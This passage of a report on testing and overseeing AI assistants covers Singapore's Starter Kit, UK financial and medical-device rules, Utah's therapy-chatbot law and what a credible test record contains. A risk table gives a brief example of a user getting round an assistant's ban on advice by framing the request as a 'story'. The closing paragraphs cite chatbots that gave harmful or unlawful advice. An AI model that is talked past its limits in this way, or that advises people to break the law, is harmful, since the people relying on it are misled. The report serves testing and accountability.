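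Disclaimers may still reduce confusion. EconoTimes reported that 44% of the younger respondents in a July 2026 survey wrongly believed financial information from AI was regulated. The survey covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some.

The outcome of this dispute matters less to a regulated firm with its own assistant, because the rules on advice apply to the firm in the same way whether the assistant or an employee recommends a fund.

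### Singapore's Starter Kit

The FCA's rules leave a firm to work out what a good test looks like. Singapore's *Starter Kit* gives much more practical help, but it is voluntary. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and on a consultation with over 60. It covers five risks. The right-hand column applies them to the pension assistant:

| Risk | What can go wrong | Pension example |
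|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Wrong or invented output | Gives the minimum age as 50 |
| Bias in decision making | Systematically unfair recommendations or decisions | Sends older members to a person less often when they need one |
| Undesirable content | Harmful, illegal or policy-violating output | Tells a member to transfer |
| Data leakage | Disclosure of sensitive information | Reveals another member's balance |
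| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Users override the safety measures | A member gets round the ban on advice by asking for a "story" |

Unauthorised advice doesn't have its own category. It fits best under undesirable content, because that includes anything that breaks the operator's policy. An operator that runs a standard set of tests for hate speech and violence could therefore tick off "undesirable content" without checking for unauthorised advice, so it has to write its own tests for that.

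For hallucination and inaccuracy, the kit recommends two black-box tests of the whole application. In the first, testers ask questions within the assistant's subject and check whether the answers are accurate and grounded. In the second, they ask questions outside that subject and check that the assistant responds suitably instead of making something up. For a pension assistant, the first test might include "What is the minimum pension age?" and the second "How do I claim a refund on a train ticket?"

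Testers then examine the application's internal steps, especially retrieval. The kit recommends this even when the answers look fine, because an assistant can retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly. That could easily happen with the pension age, which a model may know from training. The assistant would pass the first test but fail after the rule changed, because it had never used the document that the operator updated.

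The tester can check a component alone or compare the whole assistant with and without it. The g-AMIE trial did not include that comparison.

Following the kit leaves an operator with several kinds of evidence:

- the risks it considered relevant, and the threshold it set for each
- the test questions, with reference answers or marking criteria
- the measure it used, and the person or software that did the marking
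- results from repeated runs, with confidence intervals
- a sample of a judge model's verdicts that human experts have checked.

IMDA sensibly doesn't set a universal pass mark, since a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. But this means outsiders can learn very little from an operator's claim that it met its threshold unless they know what the threshold was and whether the operator set it before seeing the results.

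The kit mainly covers testing before launch, but also monitoring and retesting. The Consumer Duty leaves most of the method to the firm but requires monitoring for as long as customers use the service. A pension provider could use the kit to design its tests and the Duty to decide what else it needs to monitor.

### A medical duty and a US one

In Great Britain, software is generally a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Since 16 June 2025, the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 have required manufacturers to run a system for monitoring their devices in use. Manufacturers must report a serious incident to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner if it involves a death or a serious threat to public health.

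These rules would probably cover an assistant that diagnoses patients but not one that only repeats general health guidance, so a guardrail against diagnosing may also help to keep an assistant outside them. The rules place the duty on the manufacturer, whereas the Consumer Duty applies to the firm that deals with the customer, even if another company built the assistant.

Utah's HB 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025, covers chatbots that people could reasonably mistake for a therapist. The supplier must make the chatbot disclose that it is AI and not a human before the user can access its features, and again whenever the user asks.

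The Utah law makes testing optional but gives suppliers a strong reason to do it. A supplier accused by the state of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if it wrote a policy that meets the law's requirements, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the supplier tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to make sure it poses no greater risk to users than a licensed therapist would. The supplier must also keep documents on matters such as the underlying models, the training data and its continuing work on accuracy and safety.

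This arrangement is clever because the evidence has to exist before anything goes wrong, so a supplier can't claim the defence with a policy written after a complaint. It is still hard to see how anyone would prove "no greater risk" than a therapist, when even the g-AMIE trial's narrower results on advice had wide margins of error.

### What a credible test record contains

No single source above gives a complete list of what to keep, so the table combines the kit, the Mills Review, the FCA's rules and the testing problems described in earlier sections. The example entries are invented. The last column applies to firms the FCA regulates, and "Recommended" means that no rule specifically requires the item.

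| Item | Example for the pension assistant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Explains pension ages and tax; gives no recommendations | Recommended |
| Versions | Model, instructions, search settings and guardrail thresholds, with the date of each change | Recommended |
| Source dates | When each document took effect, when it expires and who last checked it | Recommended |
| Test set | 1,000 sampled member questions, 200 drafts containing advice, and reference answers by two specialists | Testing required where appropriate; contents up to the firm |
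| Error rates | Advice missed by the guardrail: 6 of 200, or 3.0% (95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%) | Recommended |
| Known failures | Sometimes leaves out the 2028 rise when asked about ill health | Complaint records required; a wider list recommended |
| Monitoring | Staff review 200 displayed answers and 100 blocked drafts each week | Required; method up to the firm |
| Who may stop the service | Head of member services or a named deputy, at any hour | Accountable senior manager required; a named person with an off switch recommended |

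The error rates need separate lines for inaccurate, ungrounded and unpermitted answers, each with the number of cases as well as the percentage. The results also need to include false alarms and the answer rate. A regulator can't tell from a single figure such as "97% safe" whether the other 3% were clumsy refusals or recommendations to transfer a pension.

Some of the recommended items may be necessary in practice. The record-keeping rule doesn't mention model versions, for example, but the FCA would find it hard to check a firm's compliance without knowing which model, documents and guardrails produced a disputed answer.

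A member who gets an incomplete answer in December 2026 may not discover the problem until they try to withdraw money in May 2028. By then the provider may have changed the model several times and replaced the page that the answer came from. To investigate a complaint, the provider needs the original question and answer, the passages that the model received, and the versions of the model and page in use that day. It should agree with its data protection staff how long to keep these records, since members' questions can contain details about their health and money.

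Operators will probably be more reluctant to write the list of known failures than any other item, because a claimant's lawyer could ask for it. But without the list, staff can't warn members about a fault or check that an update has fixed it. An operator with nothing to show is also in a poor position if a case goes ahead, as Air Canada found when it gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

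The person authorised to stop the service needs clear grounds for doing so. The provider could decide in advance, for instance, that after one confirmed case of the assistant recommending a pension transfer, it will switch off answers about transfers until someone finds the cause. Tessa's operator took it offline within a day or so of the first public complaint. MyCity's chatbot stayed up for almost two years after reporters showed that it was telling businesses to break the law.
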